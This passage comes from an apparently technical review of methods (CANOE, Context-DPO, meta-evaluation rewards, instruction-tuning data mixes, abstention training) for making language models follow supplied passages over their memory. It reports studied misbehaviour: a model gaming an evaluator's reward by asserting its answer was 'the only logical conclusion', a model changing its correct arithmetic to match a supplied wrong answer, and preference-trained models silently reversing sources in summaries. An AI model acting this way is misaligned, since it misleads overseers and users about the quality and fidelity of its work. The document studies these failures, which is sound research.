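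The effect carried over to Natural Questions passages edited by entity substitution, where the trained models gave the passage's answer 89% to 98% of the time, compared with 51% to 61% before training. The opinion-based prompt alone reached 78% to 87%. The models also got better at using a single new fact stated in the prompt, such as that Nissan is located in China. With one worked example, their accuracy on questions that depended on such facts rose from 54–67% to 71–74%.

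The fine-tuning baseline looks suspiciously weak. It raised the scores for a single false fact by less than 2 points, although supervised fine-tuning on counterfactual passages worked well in both KAFT and *KnowPO*. The comparison shows that DPO works, but it is not strong evidence that a model needs to see rejected responses.

To check whether the training damaged what the models knew, Bi and colleagues tested them without a passage on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. No score fell by more than 2.2 points. They did not run a test in which the passage was false and the true answer counted as correct, but their ConFiQA results indicate how the models would do. On questions with a single false fact, the share of responses containing the true answer fell from 26–44% to 3–13%. The models kept their knowledge after training but used it much less when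 a passage contradicted it.

### Four kinds of question and three rewards

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, wanted to improve summaries and long answers as well as short ones. Their method, CANOE, uses reinforcement learning with fixed scoring rules. GPT-4o turned Wikidata facts into 10,000 training questions with passages:

- 2,000 straightforward questions, where the passage states the answer.
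- 2,000 reasoning questions, where the model has to connect two to four facts.
- 1,000 "inconsistent" questions, which combine the passages of up to three reasoning questions in random order, so that the model has to find the relevant one.
- 5,000 counterfactual questions, which are versions of the other three kinds with a false answer. GPT-4o wrote these passages around the false fact, so there was no name to swap afterwards.

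Every passage supports an answer, so the model gets no practice in abstaining.

For each question, the model writes some reasoning, a long answer in full sentences and a short answer of a few words. Three rules each award 1 point or none:

R = R_accuracy + R_proxy + R_format

The model earns the accuracy point if its short answer exactly matches the expected one, and the format point if the three parts have the right labels. The proxy point is for the long answer, which is hard to check with a rule. The software replaces the passage with the model's long answer and asks the question again. If the model gives the expected short answer, the long answer earns the point. For the edited Kyiv passage, a long answer that places Kyiv in South America should pass. One that only calls Kyiv the capital of Ukraine would probably fail, because the model would have to answer from memory.

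CANOE trains the model with a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same question, in this case seven. If two responses score 3 points and five score 1, the average is 1.57, so training makes the two higher-scoring responses more probable and the other five less probable. If all seven score the same, the model learns nothing from that question.

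The proxy reward was important. When trained with ordinary GRPO on the same questions, the model learned to copy fragments of text whatever the task. When asked to simplify a passage about the first Pokémon games, it replied only "Pocket Monsters Red and Green". GPT-4o rated the quality of its long answers at 23.5 on average, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with CANOE.

### How far CANOE's gains carry over

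Si and colleagues tested CANOE on 11 tasks and also retrained models with Context-DPO. Supervised fine-tuning used the same 10,000 questions as CANOE. In these results for Llama 3 8B, the first five rows give the percentage of correct answers, and the last three give the percentage of responses that a fact-checking model judged fully supported by the source.

| Test | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | Context-DPO | CANOE |
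|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConFiQA | 58.2 | 70.3 | 72.9 | 80.9 |
| ConFiQA with unedited passages | 59.3 | 59.9 | 59.5 | 84.9 |
| Natural Questions, edited passages | 45.2 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 73.4 |
| *FaithEval*, invented evidence | 52.0 | 43.0 | 37.5 | 74.6 |
| Four question sets with retrieved pages | 44.8 | 21.0 | 43.8 | 51.7 |
| News summaries | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.2 | 74.4 |
| Simplified text | 77.1 | 74.2 | 78.2 | 84.4 |
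| Long answers | 58.5 | 55.3 | 59.1 | 64.9 |

(Llama 3's untrained ConFiQA score is higher here than in the earlier table, presumably because the prompts differ and because a response that contains both answers now counts as correct.)

Context-DPO made Llama 3 follow edited passages more often but lowered its *FaithEval* score by 14.5 points. The same happened with Qwen2.5 7B, whose *FaithEval* score fell from 56.1% to 45.7%. Learning to accept a swapped name evidently does not guarantee that a model will follow other kinds of false text. Supervised fine-tuning also lowered the score, which suggests that the problem is narrow training data rather than the DPO loss.

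CANOE improved every score, including on tasks very unlike its training questions. It also did better than untrained models on three Chinese datasets. ConFiQA is a weaker test of transfer because CANOE's training questions use the same 41 kinds of fact, such as citizenship and employer.

But much of the improvement may be unrelated to how the model resolves conflicts. CANOE gained 25.6 points with unedited passages, where memory and text agree, and 22.7 points with edited ones, so the model must have become better at finding the answer or stating it in the expected form. Context-DPO gained 14.7 points with edited passages and almost nothing with unedited ones, so its effect was specific to conflicts. The CANOE models also benefited from the prompt used in their training, which asks for reasoning first, whereas the other models received separate prompts for each task.

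About three quarters of the gain remained without training on false passages. When Si and colleagues replaced the counterfactual questions with the same number of factual ones, average accuracy on the short-answer tasks rose from 51.9% before training to 67.8%, compared with 73.1% for the full method. This fits Li and colleagues' results with cleaner training data.

Si and colleagues did not test whether models trained with CANOE give the true answer when a passage is deliberately false. They asked the *FaithEval* questions without a passage and found that CANOE preserved the models' accuracy. CANOE also gained 6.9 points in the tests with retrieved pages, which count the true answer as correct, but those pages are noisy rather than deliberately false, and some lack the answer.

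### Asking the model whether it was faithful

CANOE needs an expected answer for every training question. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried rewards that come from questions about the response. An evaluator, which can be the model itself, reads the response and answers yes or no. The reward depends on p_k, the probability of "yes" for question k, and on a weight w_k for that question:

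r = Σ w_k log p_k

With a single question and a weight of 1, a probability of 90% gives a reward of −0.11 and a probability of 20% gives −1.61.

Rentschler and Roberts trained the base version of Qwen3 4B, which has no chatbot training, on 1,600 questions from eight ordinary reading datasets, none of them from *FaithEval*. For faithfulness, the evaluator judged whether the context supports the answer, regardless of whether the answer seems right, and whether the response uses only information from the context. In a separate question, the evaluator saw the correct answer and judged whether the response matched it.

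| Reward in training | *FaithEval*, counterfactual part | Average on the eight reading datasets |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 28.2% | 32.8% |
| Exact match with the correct answer | 61.8% | 62.1% |
| Exact match plus the three questions | 70.4% | 57.0% |

The extra questions improved *FaithEval* accuracy by 8.6 points, or about 26 of the 300 test questions. The exact-match reward alone had already added 33.6 points, again without any counterfactual passages. All the prompts told the model to rely on the context even if it seemed wrong, so the model may have partly learned to follow this instruction.

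The questions lowered accuracy on the reading datasets. Most of the decline came from DROP, where accuracy fell from 50.7% to 24.2%. Many DROP questions require counting or arithmetic, and the evaluator may not have accepted a calculated number as supported by the context.

This experiment used correct answers in both the exact-match reward and the third question, although Rentschler and Roberts present their method as a way to train without them. There is some reason to keep them. In a long training run on school mathematics with only the question "Is the answer correct?", accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% and then collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to make the evaluator answer yes by writing, for example, that its answer was the only logical conclusion. Using four evaluators did not prevent this, but showing the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of the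 problems largely did.

Rentschler and Roberts did not test false passages with the truth as the correct answer, but a separate mathematics experiment comes closer. Problems came with correct answers during training and wrong ones at test time. Models trained with rewards for correct answers tended to justify whatever answer they were given. In one case, a model correctly worked out a total of 366 downloads, then changed one of its figures to reach the supplied answer of 540. When the evaluator was instead asked whether the reasoning led logically from the problem to an answer, the trained model got over 80% right despite the wrong answers in the prompt.

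The experiment used short hints rather than documents, and a model can check a sum more easily than a drug dose. Still, it shows a danger in rewarding correct answers when the supplied text is always right. The model can earn the reward by copying the text, and may then copy it even when it is wrong.

### When preference training makes models misreport a source

Most chat models have had some preference training, usually to make them helpful and safe. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* that this training can make models less faithful to sources that contradict what they have learned. They wrote 940 pairs of documents, with each document presented as the findings of a large study. The documents in a pair differ only in their main claim, which agrees with the model's trained views in one and opposes them in the other. The model has to summarize each document.

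A summary counts as faithful if it reports the claim as written, even if the model adds a separate note disagreeing with it. The main measure is the difference between the two faithfulness rates:

FaithGap = rate for agreeing sources − rate for opposing sources

All 22 models tested had a positive gap, from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Zahraei and colleagues could track the gap across successive training stages for two families of open models. The final stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

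| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 6.3 | 26.1 | 23.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 4.2 | 31.2 | 31.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5.0 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 12.3 | 24.7 | 21.0 |

DPO also made the errors harder to notice. On topics such as health misinformation and social bias, Tulu 3 70B reported the opposite of what the source claimed, without any warning, in 6.2% of summaries before DPO and 46.9% after. On 328 real health-misinformation posts from Reddit, models asked directly for a summary were unfaithful 37% to 46% of the time, but they mostly softened the claim and almost never reversed it.

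Zahraei and colleagues suggest that the preference data label a faithful summary of a harmful claim as the response to reject. Their experiments support this only in part. When they removed the safety examples and repeated the training, the gap on safety topics fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points, but the overall gap fell only from 21.8 to 20.2, and the gap for factual and mathematical claims grew from 20.8 to 25.0. Most of the overall gap must therefore have other causes.

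The preference signal may also reward correcting a source. Zahraei and colleagues used the Tulu 3 reward model, which scores responses during training, to compare faithful and unfaithful responses written from templates. It scored the faithful response higher 97% of the time on contested political and historical topics, but only 23% of the time when the source contradicted an established fact.

Better preference pairs seem to narrow the gap. Zahraei and colleagues took the pre-DPO version of Tulu 3 8B and trained it on 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response summarized an opposing source faithfully. The gap was 10.7 points, compared with 21.6 after ordinary DPO. They did not measure whether the new model was less safe or less capable.

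The new pairs may have contributed less than this comparison suggests. Before any DPO, the same model had a gap of only 6.3 points in the main test, although that test, unlike this comparison, included a general system prompt. Leaving out the ordinary preference data could therefore explain much of the improvement.

Asking a model to reason first, as CANOE does, is not enough by itself, and it widened Llama 3.1 70B's gap from 26.1 to 40.7 points. An instruction to report the source faithfully helped most models but lowered Gemma 3 12B's faithfulness on opposing sources from 86.7% to 80.1%. The instruction also told the model not to add its own knowledge or opinions, which ruled out the separate disclaimers it had been using.

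This study scores fidelity to the source, so it did not test whether models give the true answer when the passage is false. A summary can be both faithful and truthful, though, because a model can report a false claim accurately and then add that it is false.

### What reinforcement learning needs to see first

Researchers can write the preferred response themselves in DPO, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce a good response before it can earn a reward for it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how much this requirement matters, using small language models they trained from scratch on 9 million text-puzzle games.

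In one puzzle, a key normally opens a chest four times out of five. In 5% of games, however, the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After k failed attempts with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is:

π(k) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This gives 21% after one failure and 57% after two. Switching to the hammer is better above 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then switches. The models initially chose the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two, much like the games they had learned from. After reinforcement learning with GRPO, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. The training therefore made the models follow their learned habit more after one failure, when that was the better choice, and follow the new evidence more after two, when switching was better.

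This worked only if the models already switched often enough. When they switched in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures in the original games, they learned to switch in 9 of 10 training runs with small groups. When they switched in at most 1 of 232 such decisions, they learned it in none of 90 runs. Switching became even rarer in those runs because using the key kept earning rewards.

The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. A run had an even chance with about 35 such groups and a 90% chance with about 80. More training could make up for the switch being rare, since with four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned it even at a rate of 1 in 232.

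This limit is probably not serious when training a model to follow a passage. Llama 3 already gave the passage's answer to more than half of the ConFiQA questions before CANOE training, so nearly every group of seven attempts would include a success. Even if a model followed the passage only once in 1,000 attempts, a group of seven would have a 1 − 0.999^7, or 0.7%, chance of including a success. CANOE goes through its 5,000 counterfactual questions twice, so about 70 groups would include one. If the model followed the passage only once in 10,000 attempts, about 7 groups would.

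These numbers are only a rough guide. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that the threshold changes with the training settings, and their largest model had 85 million parameters. Their puzzles contain no passages, so they did not test false passages.

Reinforcement training can only reward answers that the model produces, and this limit could matter more for training a model to reject a false document. When Jeripity Venkata told eight models to answer only from a document with a believable error, none of them gave the true answer. A reward for the true answer would have nothing to reinforce under that prompt, so a developer would first need to change the prompt or fine-tune the model on written examples.

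## How the mix of training examples shapes what is learned

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by instruction tuning, which is supervised fine-tuning on a broad set of requests and good responses. Some requests come with a text to read, so this training should make the model better at using what the user supplies. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that the model does improve at first, but further training reverses much of the gain.

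They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B on three public instruction datasets (TULU, Alpaca and UltraChat) for up to two passes through the data, and tested the models repeatedly along the way. The tests all set the prompt against the model's memory:

- Biographies of 500 real people, in which software had swapped names and other details.
- 400 questions about invented world events, with passages by ChatGPT that gave the answer at varying positions.
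- Requests to finish a famous saying with the wrong word. One asks for a phrase that ends in "heavy" and supplies the opening "Absence makes the heart grow".

As Llama 2 trained on TULU, the share of its answers that followed the prompt rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. On invented events alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before falling. The average score on four standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge, science and reading comprehension kept rising long after this decline began, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed it. The same rise and fall, which Goyal and colleagues call context-parametric inversion, appeared with all three models and all three datasets. Telling the model to prioritize the context did not prevent it.

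Overfitting is an unlikely cause of the decline, because on the famous sayings the peak came well before the model had seen all the training data once. Memorized facts don't explain it either, because removing the roughly 5% of Alpaca examples that mention countries or their capitals did not stop the decline on a test about capitals. Only about 30% of Alpaca examples include a text to read, but this shortage doesn't explain the decline, since Llama 2 showed the same pattern when it trained on those examples alone.

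The pattern also appeared after training on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word. In the KAFT experiments, the damage seemed to come from passages that did not support the target answer. SQuAD has hardly any of those, so clean passages are evidently not enough to prevent the pattern.

### Why passages that agree with memory do harm

Suppose a passage says that Emmy loved playing the violin, and the question is which instrument Emmy played. The model needs the passage to answer, but if the passage and question were about Einstein, it could answer from memory. Goyal and colleagues call the Emmy example context-critical and the Einstein example non-context-critical. They distinguish the two by removing the passage and measuring how improbable the correct response is under the model. If it is very improbable, the model needed the passage.

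In a long response, the model may need the request to predict some words but not others. If a request names a country and asks for its five top goalscorers, the model needs the country to produce the first name. During training, however, it sees the correct earlier names when it predicts each later one, so it can infer the later names from those instead of from the country.

The theory uses a model with one layer and one attention head. Its input is a context word c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The score of a possible answer a is:

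score(a) = σ_c v_c(a) + σ_s v_s(a) + σ_r v_r(a)

Each σ is the share of attention that a word receives, and each v(a) is how strongly that word favors the answer a. In a context-critical example, the subject hardly favors the right answer at all. In a non-context-critical one, it favors the right answer even more strongly than the context does, because the model learned the fact in pretraining. If training adjusts only the attention, it proceeds as follows:

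1. The model starts out badly wrong on the context-critical examples. Large errors cause large adjustments, so attention moves from the subject to the context.
2. The model now gets these examples mostly right, and they cause little further adjustment.
3. The other examples have become slightly harder, because attention has moved away from the subject that favored their answers. They now cause the larger adjustments, and attention moves back to the subject.
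4. On a counterfactual passage, context and subject favor different answers, so this return of attention makes the remembered answer more probable again.

An invented example shows how the balance can tip. Assume that attention moves only between context and subject, and that the scores of all wrong answers stay fixed. If p is the probability of the right answer, the pull of one example toward the context is:

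pull = (1 − p) × (v_c − v_s)

Let v_c be 5 in both examples, and let v_s be 0 for Emmy and 7 for Einstein.

| Example | p at the start | Pull toward context | p after attention has moved | Pull toward context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmy | 20% | +4.00 | 95% | +0.25 |
| Einstein | 95% | −0.10 | 77% | −0.46 |
| Both | | +3.90 | | −0.21 |

The Einstein passage contains the right answer, yet training on it ends up reducing the attention that passages receive.

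Two further results make the outlook worse for ordinary instruction data. Questions with no passage, which ask only for a remembered fact, add to the pull toward the subject from the start of training. When training can also change what each word favors, the model begins to memorize that Emmy played the violin. That example then stops being context-critical, so the balance of the data can shift during training even though the examples stay the same.

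The proof covers only two training steps at a suitably chosen learning rate, and it assumes that at least half of the training examples are context-critical. It shows that a very simple model can behave this way, but does not by itself explain Llama 2's behavior. Llama 2's attention to the context did rise and then fall during training on Alpaca, but Goyal and colleagues do not claim that this caused the change in its answers.

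### How far filtering and counterfactual data help

The filtering experiments are stronger evidence. Goyal and colleagues removed the quarter of examples whose responses the model could predict most easily without the passage. Reliance on context then barely fell during training on Alpaca, and did not fall at all on SQuAD. The model trained on the filtered Alpaca data scored lower on the standard tests than the one trained on the full dataset, which is unsurprising given how much data was removed. Filtering is also impossible for many instruction datasets, because they store the request and its passage as one block of text.

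Counterfactual passages are the obvious alternative. When the context word and the target are both "Chiang Mai", attention to "Thailand" leads to the wrong answer, so training on the example shifts attention back to the context. Goyal and colleagues added Natural Questions passages edited by entity substitution. With Alpaca, where they added passages equal to 10% of the original data, the model followed the edited biographies noticeably more often but did no better on the famous sayings. With TULU, where the additions equaled only 1%, performance on the biographies barely improved and the decline continued.

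The benefit was therefore limited to conflicts similar to those in the added data. Training on entity substitution helped the model handle swapped names in passages, but had no measurable effect on how well it followed an instruction to end a proverb badly. This limit is more serious than the drop in *FaithEval* scores after Context-DPO, because here even the model's general tendency to follow the prompt did not improve.

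The added data also lowered accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62% in the Alpaca experiment. Goyal and colleagues suggest that accuracy fell because SQuAD's answers are true and counterfactual examples discourage true answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since a model that had learned to follow the passage would still answer SQuAD questions correctly. KAFT, which used a smaller share of counterfactual examples, kept its accuracy on ordinary passages. The Alpaca model may have learned something narrower, such as avoiding the answer it would give without the passage, though the experiment doesn't test this.

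They also tried updating only the parameters that determine attention, to limit how much the model could memorize during training. This helped on the invented events but not on the biographies or the sayings, and it could lower the standard scores. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses the counterfactual remedy anyway, adding ConFiQA's edited passages to its training data to counter the drift toward memory.

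### Marking the examples that need their context

Filtering discards data that a chatbot may need for other purposes. Wang, Bai and colleagues instead keep all the examples and mark the ones that depend on the user's text (*On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, 2024).

They started with a simpler failure than a knowledge conflict. In a needle-in-a-haystack test, the model has to retrieve one sentence hidden in a long, unrelated text, such as a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Although nothing in the models' memory conflicts with that sentence, most of the eight open models they tested made more errors after instruction tuning than before.

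Much of the loss depended on the chat template, the set of markers that separate the user's text from the model's reply. Llama 2 13B's chat version recalled 92.1% of the key words with the template and 95.8% without it, so the training had not removed the ability to find the sentence. With the template, the models attended less to the user's text and more to the beginning of their own reply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models learned this from training examples whose responses hardly depend on the user's input.

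Raising the attention to the user's text by hand brought Llama 2 13B back up to 93.8%, but slightly lowered its accuracy on DROP, where answers often require arithmetic. The better remedy was to change the training data. Wang and colleagues scored each response Y by how much attention its words pay to the user's text X:

score(Y) = average over words y in Y of [max over heads h of Σ Att_h(y, x)]

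The sum runs over all the words x in X, and the maximum selects the attention head that gives the most attention to the user's text. The scores come from a single middle layer of TinyLlama, a small model. If a response scored above 0.6, the software appended an indicator token to the user's request. At test time, the developer adds the same token to any request where the context matters.

Few examples qualified. These results are for Llama 2 7B, with ordinary instruction tuning before each arrow and indicator training after it. MT-Bench rates general chat responses out of 10.

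| Training data | Share marked | Needle test | SQuAD | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 10% | 33.8% → 70.1% | 76.8% → 79.1% | 6.5 → 5.7 |
| UltraChat | 18% | 98.5% → 97.3% | 83.8% → 85.8% | 5.7 → 5.8 |
| WizardLM | 23% | 73.8% → 92.5% | 82.9% → 83.1% | 5.8 → 6.2 |

SQuAD accuracy rose by 0.2 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Scores on the needle test improved a great deal where ordinary tuning had done badly, and had little room to improve elsewhere. MT-Bench scores fell in three cases, most sharply on ShareGPT, which had the lowest share of marked examples. Wang and colleagues warn that the token can become associated with other features of the marked examples, such as their style, especially when these examples are few and differ a lot from the rest.

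The token works much like the stated intents of Minder and colleagues, except that an automatic score decides which training examples receive it. None of these tests contains a knowledge conflict, so better retrieval here doesn't guarantee that the model would accept an edited passage over its memory. The main results compare two ways of training. They add the token to every test prompt, so they don't measure how much leaving it out changes the model's behavior.

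### Training with and without passages

In *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one version of each model on about 29,000 instruction examples with relevant passages and another version without passages. They tested both versions on 11 datasets with a passage in the prompt. One was the edited Natural Questions set of Zhou and colleagues, where the passage's false answer counts as correct.

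| Base model | Average of 11 datasets: trained without passages | Trained with passages | Edited passages: trained without | Trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 |

The gain of 12 to 21 points on edited passages is large for unedited training data. It doesn't necessarily contradict context-parametric inversion, because Lee and colleagues tested only the finished models, and reliance on context could have been even higher earlier in training. Their comparison does show that after three epochs, models trained on data with ordinary passages were more faithful to context than models trained on data without any.

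Lee and colleagues' attention measurements are consistent with the accuracy scores. On Natural Questions, the Llama 3.1 model trained with passages attended most to the passage for 60.6% of the words it wrote, compared with 23.6% for the other version. The effect also carried over to images. When they built image-reading models on top of the two versions, the models built on the one trained with passages generally described pictures more accurately.

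The models trained with passages did worse when the prompt contained no passage. To find out why, Lee and colleagues repeated the training with false facts. A model trained on the false answers without passages memorized many of them and forgot some of what it had known. When the training included passages supporting the same answers, the model memorized fewer of them and forgot less. A model does not have to memorize as much when the passage contains the answer, which also fits the KAFT result that training on counterfactual passages hardly increased the number of false answers the models gave from memory.

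The effect of training with passages depends on which words the model is trained to predict. Lee and colleagues trained the models to predict only the response. When they also trained Llama 3.1 to predict the words of the passage, its score on edited passages fell from 72.3 to 47.0, well below the 60.7 of the model that had never trained with passages. Training a model to predict a passage rewards it for memorizing that passage. Developers who fine-tune on documents and questions together should check which words their software includes in the loss.

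For a system that receives some questions with passages and some without, a half-and-half mix gave the most balanced single model. Using two models, each trained for one type of question, did slightly better. When software chose between them based only on whether the prompt contained a passage, average accuracy was 56.7, compared with 55.6 for the best mixed model. With LoRA, the figures were 54.5 and 53.0. LoRA trains only a small set of added parameters, so a developer could store one base model with two small add-ons.

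Neither arrangement deals with bad passages. Lee and colleagues assumed that the context was always reliable, and they acknowledge that a model trained this way may repeat errors from a flawed source. Even with ordinary retrieval, the lead of the model trained with passages shrank as the number of retrieved documents rose toward 20, perhaps because more of the text was irrelevant.

### Over-answering and over-abstention

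Models need different training examples to learn to abstain when a passage lacks the answer. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* examines how to choose these examples, using PFaithBench, its benchmark of nearly identical passage pairs. In each pair, only one passage has enough information to answer the question. For example, one question asks in what year Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient passage mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient passage omits "in Massachusetts in 1852" but is otherwise identical.

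Over-answering is the rate at which a model gives any answer, right or wrong, to the insufficient passage. Over-abstention is the rate at which it declines to answer from the sufficient one. A model passes a pair only if it answers correctly from the first passage and abstains on the second:

pair accuracy = P(correct with the sufficient passage and "I don't know" with the insufficient one)

The benchmark has 3,344 pairs, and the prompt tells the model to use only the passage. Of 39 open models, 35 over-answered much more than they over-abstained. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, had an over-answering rate of 32.6% and an over-abstaining rate of 7.7%. OLMo 3 7B was one of the few with the opposite fault, with rates of 12.2% for over-answering and 48.4% for over-abstaining. Extended reasoning often made over-answering worse, raising Qwen3.6 27B's rate from 27.9% to 56.6%.

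The training experiments used reinforcement learning. When the passage was insufficient, the model earned 1 point for abstaining and lost 1 point for answering. When the passage was sufficient, it earned 1 point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and it lost 1 point for abstaining.

The first experiment varied where the examples came from. SQuAD supplied questions that need one fact from a single passage, and two other datasets supplied multi-step questions that need facts from several passages. In the mismatched versions, all the sufficient passages came from one source and all the insufficient ones from the other. In the matched version, each question appeared with both of its passages. These are the rates for Llama 3.1 8B:

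| Training | Multi-step: over-answering | Over-abstention | Single-fact: over-answering | Over-abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 6.5% | 45.4% | 6.0% |
| Answer multi-step, abstain on single-fact | 63.4% | 2.6% | 1.4% | 61.7% |
| Answer single-fact, abstain on multi-step | 3.3% | 95.6% | 83.2% | 1.1% |
| Both passages for every question | 18.1% | 10.6% | 13.7% | 7.7% |

When trained on mismatched sources, Llama learned to recognize which dataset a question came from. This shortcut earned high rewards in training because the source always predicted the right behavior, so the model did not need to judge whether the passage contained the answer. When it had learned to abstain on multi-step questions, it passed none of the 1,000 multi-step pairs, compared with 61.0% when trained on matched passages.

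The shortcut also affected answers on ConFiQA, a dataset that Llama had not trained on. On ConFiQA's original passages, the model trained to answer single-fact questions over-answered 83.2% of the time, exactly as it did on SQuAD, presumably because the short ConFiQA passages resemble SQuAD's. Matched training carried over much better, raising pair accuracy on ConFiQA's counterfactual passages from 19.1% to 42.4%.

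Unlike some other models, Qwen3 4B improved on multi-step pairs even with mismatched sources, from 32.9% to about 46%, though matched passages raised it to 60.5%. The mismatched designs are extreme, but a developer could easily create a milder version by accident by combining a good question-answering dataset with a separately downloaded set of unanswerable questions. Sun and colleagues also tested the value of matched passages in preference training.

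The second experiment kept both kinds of example and varied their proportions. Averaged over the benchmark's four parts, Llama 3.1 8B scored as follows:

| Share of examples with a sufficient passage | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.1% | 74.4% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 16.3% | 15.7% | 52.8% |
| 50% | 13.1% | 14.5% | 62.2% |
| 75% | 37.4% | 5.8% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

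The bottom row is the most relevant to ordinary practice, since many question-answering datasets contain only answerable questions. After training on these alone, a model that had abstained on about half of the insufficient passages almost never abstained. Llama 3.2 3B also almost never abstained after this training, while Qwen3 4B still abstained about a quarter of the time on the multi-step and single-fact questions.

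An equal mix worked best here, but pair accuracy gives the two situations equal weight. A search tool whose passages nearly always contain the answer might do better with more answerable examples. The balance also seems to matter little for other abilities, as scores on mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following stayed close to those of the untrained models.

### Learning to use a premise, but not when to ignore it

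PFaithBench lets a model fall back on "I don't know", but the policy of following only relevant passages requires it to fall back on its memory, so training must teach it to override some facts while keeping others available. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, tested this with "what if" questions, such as which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer, the model has to accept the premise about Paris and still remember that the tower is in Paris.

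They trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts until the models could combine two facts they had never seen combined. They then fine-tuned these models on three equally common kinds of question. Translated into real places, the questions look like this:

| Premise | Question | Right answer | Answer if the model repeats the premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in Spain | What language do people speak in Paris? | Spanish | Spain |
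| Paris is in Italy | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | Italy | Italy |
| New York is in Canada | In which country is the Eiffel Tower? | France | Canada |

Early in fine-tuning, the models learned to repeat the last item in the premise, which is correct only for the second kind of question. With more training they used this shortcut less, and their accuracy on the second kind fell. They never did well on irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the training data, so the fine-tuning taught them to use the context but not to recognize when it applied.

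Forgetting may explain the failures with irrelevant premises, since the model must then answer from memory. To test this, Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the same models to write out both steps of an ordinary question, with no premise to accept or ignore, and accuracy reached 100%. Further training therefore does not by itself erase the facts, though training a model to override them might.

Results on full-sized models were more mixed. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 160 worked examples and tested it on yes-or-no questions about causes, where guessing would score 50%. When the premise added something new, such as that heavy rain makes a boy eat vegetables, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from between 60% and 75% to about 90%. When the premise contradicted common knowledge, accuracy stayed close to 50%, though some of those questions might also puzzle people. For example, one premise is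 that heavy rain makes deserts expand, and the question is whether heavy rain helps cacti grow. With irrelevant premises, fine-tuning made GPT-4o more accurate and Llama 3.1 8B less accurate, so the small models may have failed partly because of their size.

Training on an equal mix of examples taught Llama 3.1 8B when to abstain in PFaithBench, but it did not teach the small models when to ignore a premise. In the abstention task, the Massachusetts passage alone is enough to show that the year is missing. But to decide whether a premise about Paris matters to a question about the Eiffel Tower, the model must recall where the tower is, using the same stored facts that the training is teaching it to override.

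Timing made a large difference. When Yamin and colleagues mixed the "what if" questions into the original training, while the model was still learning the facts, accuracy on even the hardest of the three kinds approached 100%. The model learned faster when a special token, similar to Wang and colleagues' indicator, marked these questions. Developers who start with someone else's finished model can't add the questions to its original training.

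## Prompts that rank the passage above memory, tested with false passages

A developer who can't retrain a model can still use the prompt to say whether a passage or the model's memory takes priority. Some of these prompts also ask the model to check the passage. Even with this apparent safeguard, a model that answers from the passage after checking it still puts the passage above its memory. Lai and Huang tested such prompts, counting only the true answer as correct, and tried to separate the effects of the check and the stated priority.

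### Three passages for every question

The FutureBench benchmark has 3,629 English questions about dated news events. Each model first answers every question without a passage. The questions it answers correctly count as known to that model, and the rest count as unknown.

Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote three passages of similar length for each question. One question was whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department, and the correct answer is Xavier Becerra.

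- The true passage supports Becerra.
- The false passage supports Julian Castro.
- The insufficient passage names neither.

Of the false passages, 96.8% are complete news accounts written around the false answer, so they resemble a well-written false document more closely than passages made by entity substitution do.

The prompts differ in source priority, in whether they ask for a check, and in what the model should do when the passage doesn't settle the question:

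| Prompt | Source that wins a conflict | Asks for a check | If the passage isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Memory | No | Use memory or abstain |
| Passage-first | Passage | No | Use memory or abstain |
| Verify | Passage | Yes | Abstain |
| Soft | Memory | Weigh both sources | Use memory or abstain |
| Adversarial-Aware | Memory | No, but warns of misleading text | Use memory or abstain |
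| Knowledge-Anchor | Memory | Answer from memory, then compare | Use memory or abstain |

The Baseline prompt already puts memory first, since it tells the model to give the answer it believes is correct. The Verify prompt makes the passage the "primary basis" for the decision but lets the model use its own knowledge to spot obvious contradictions.

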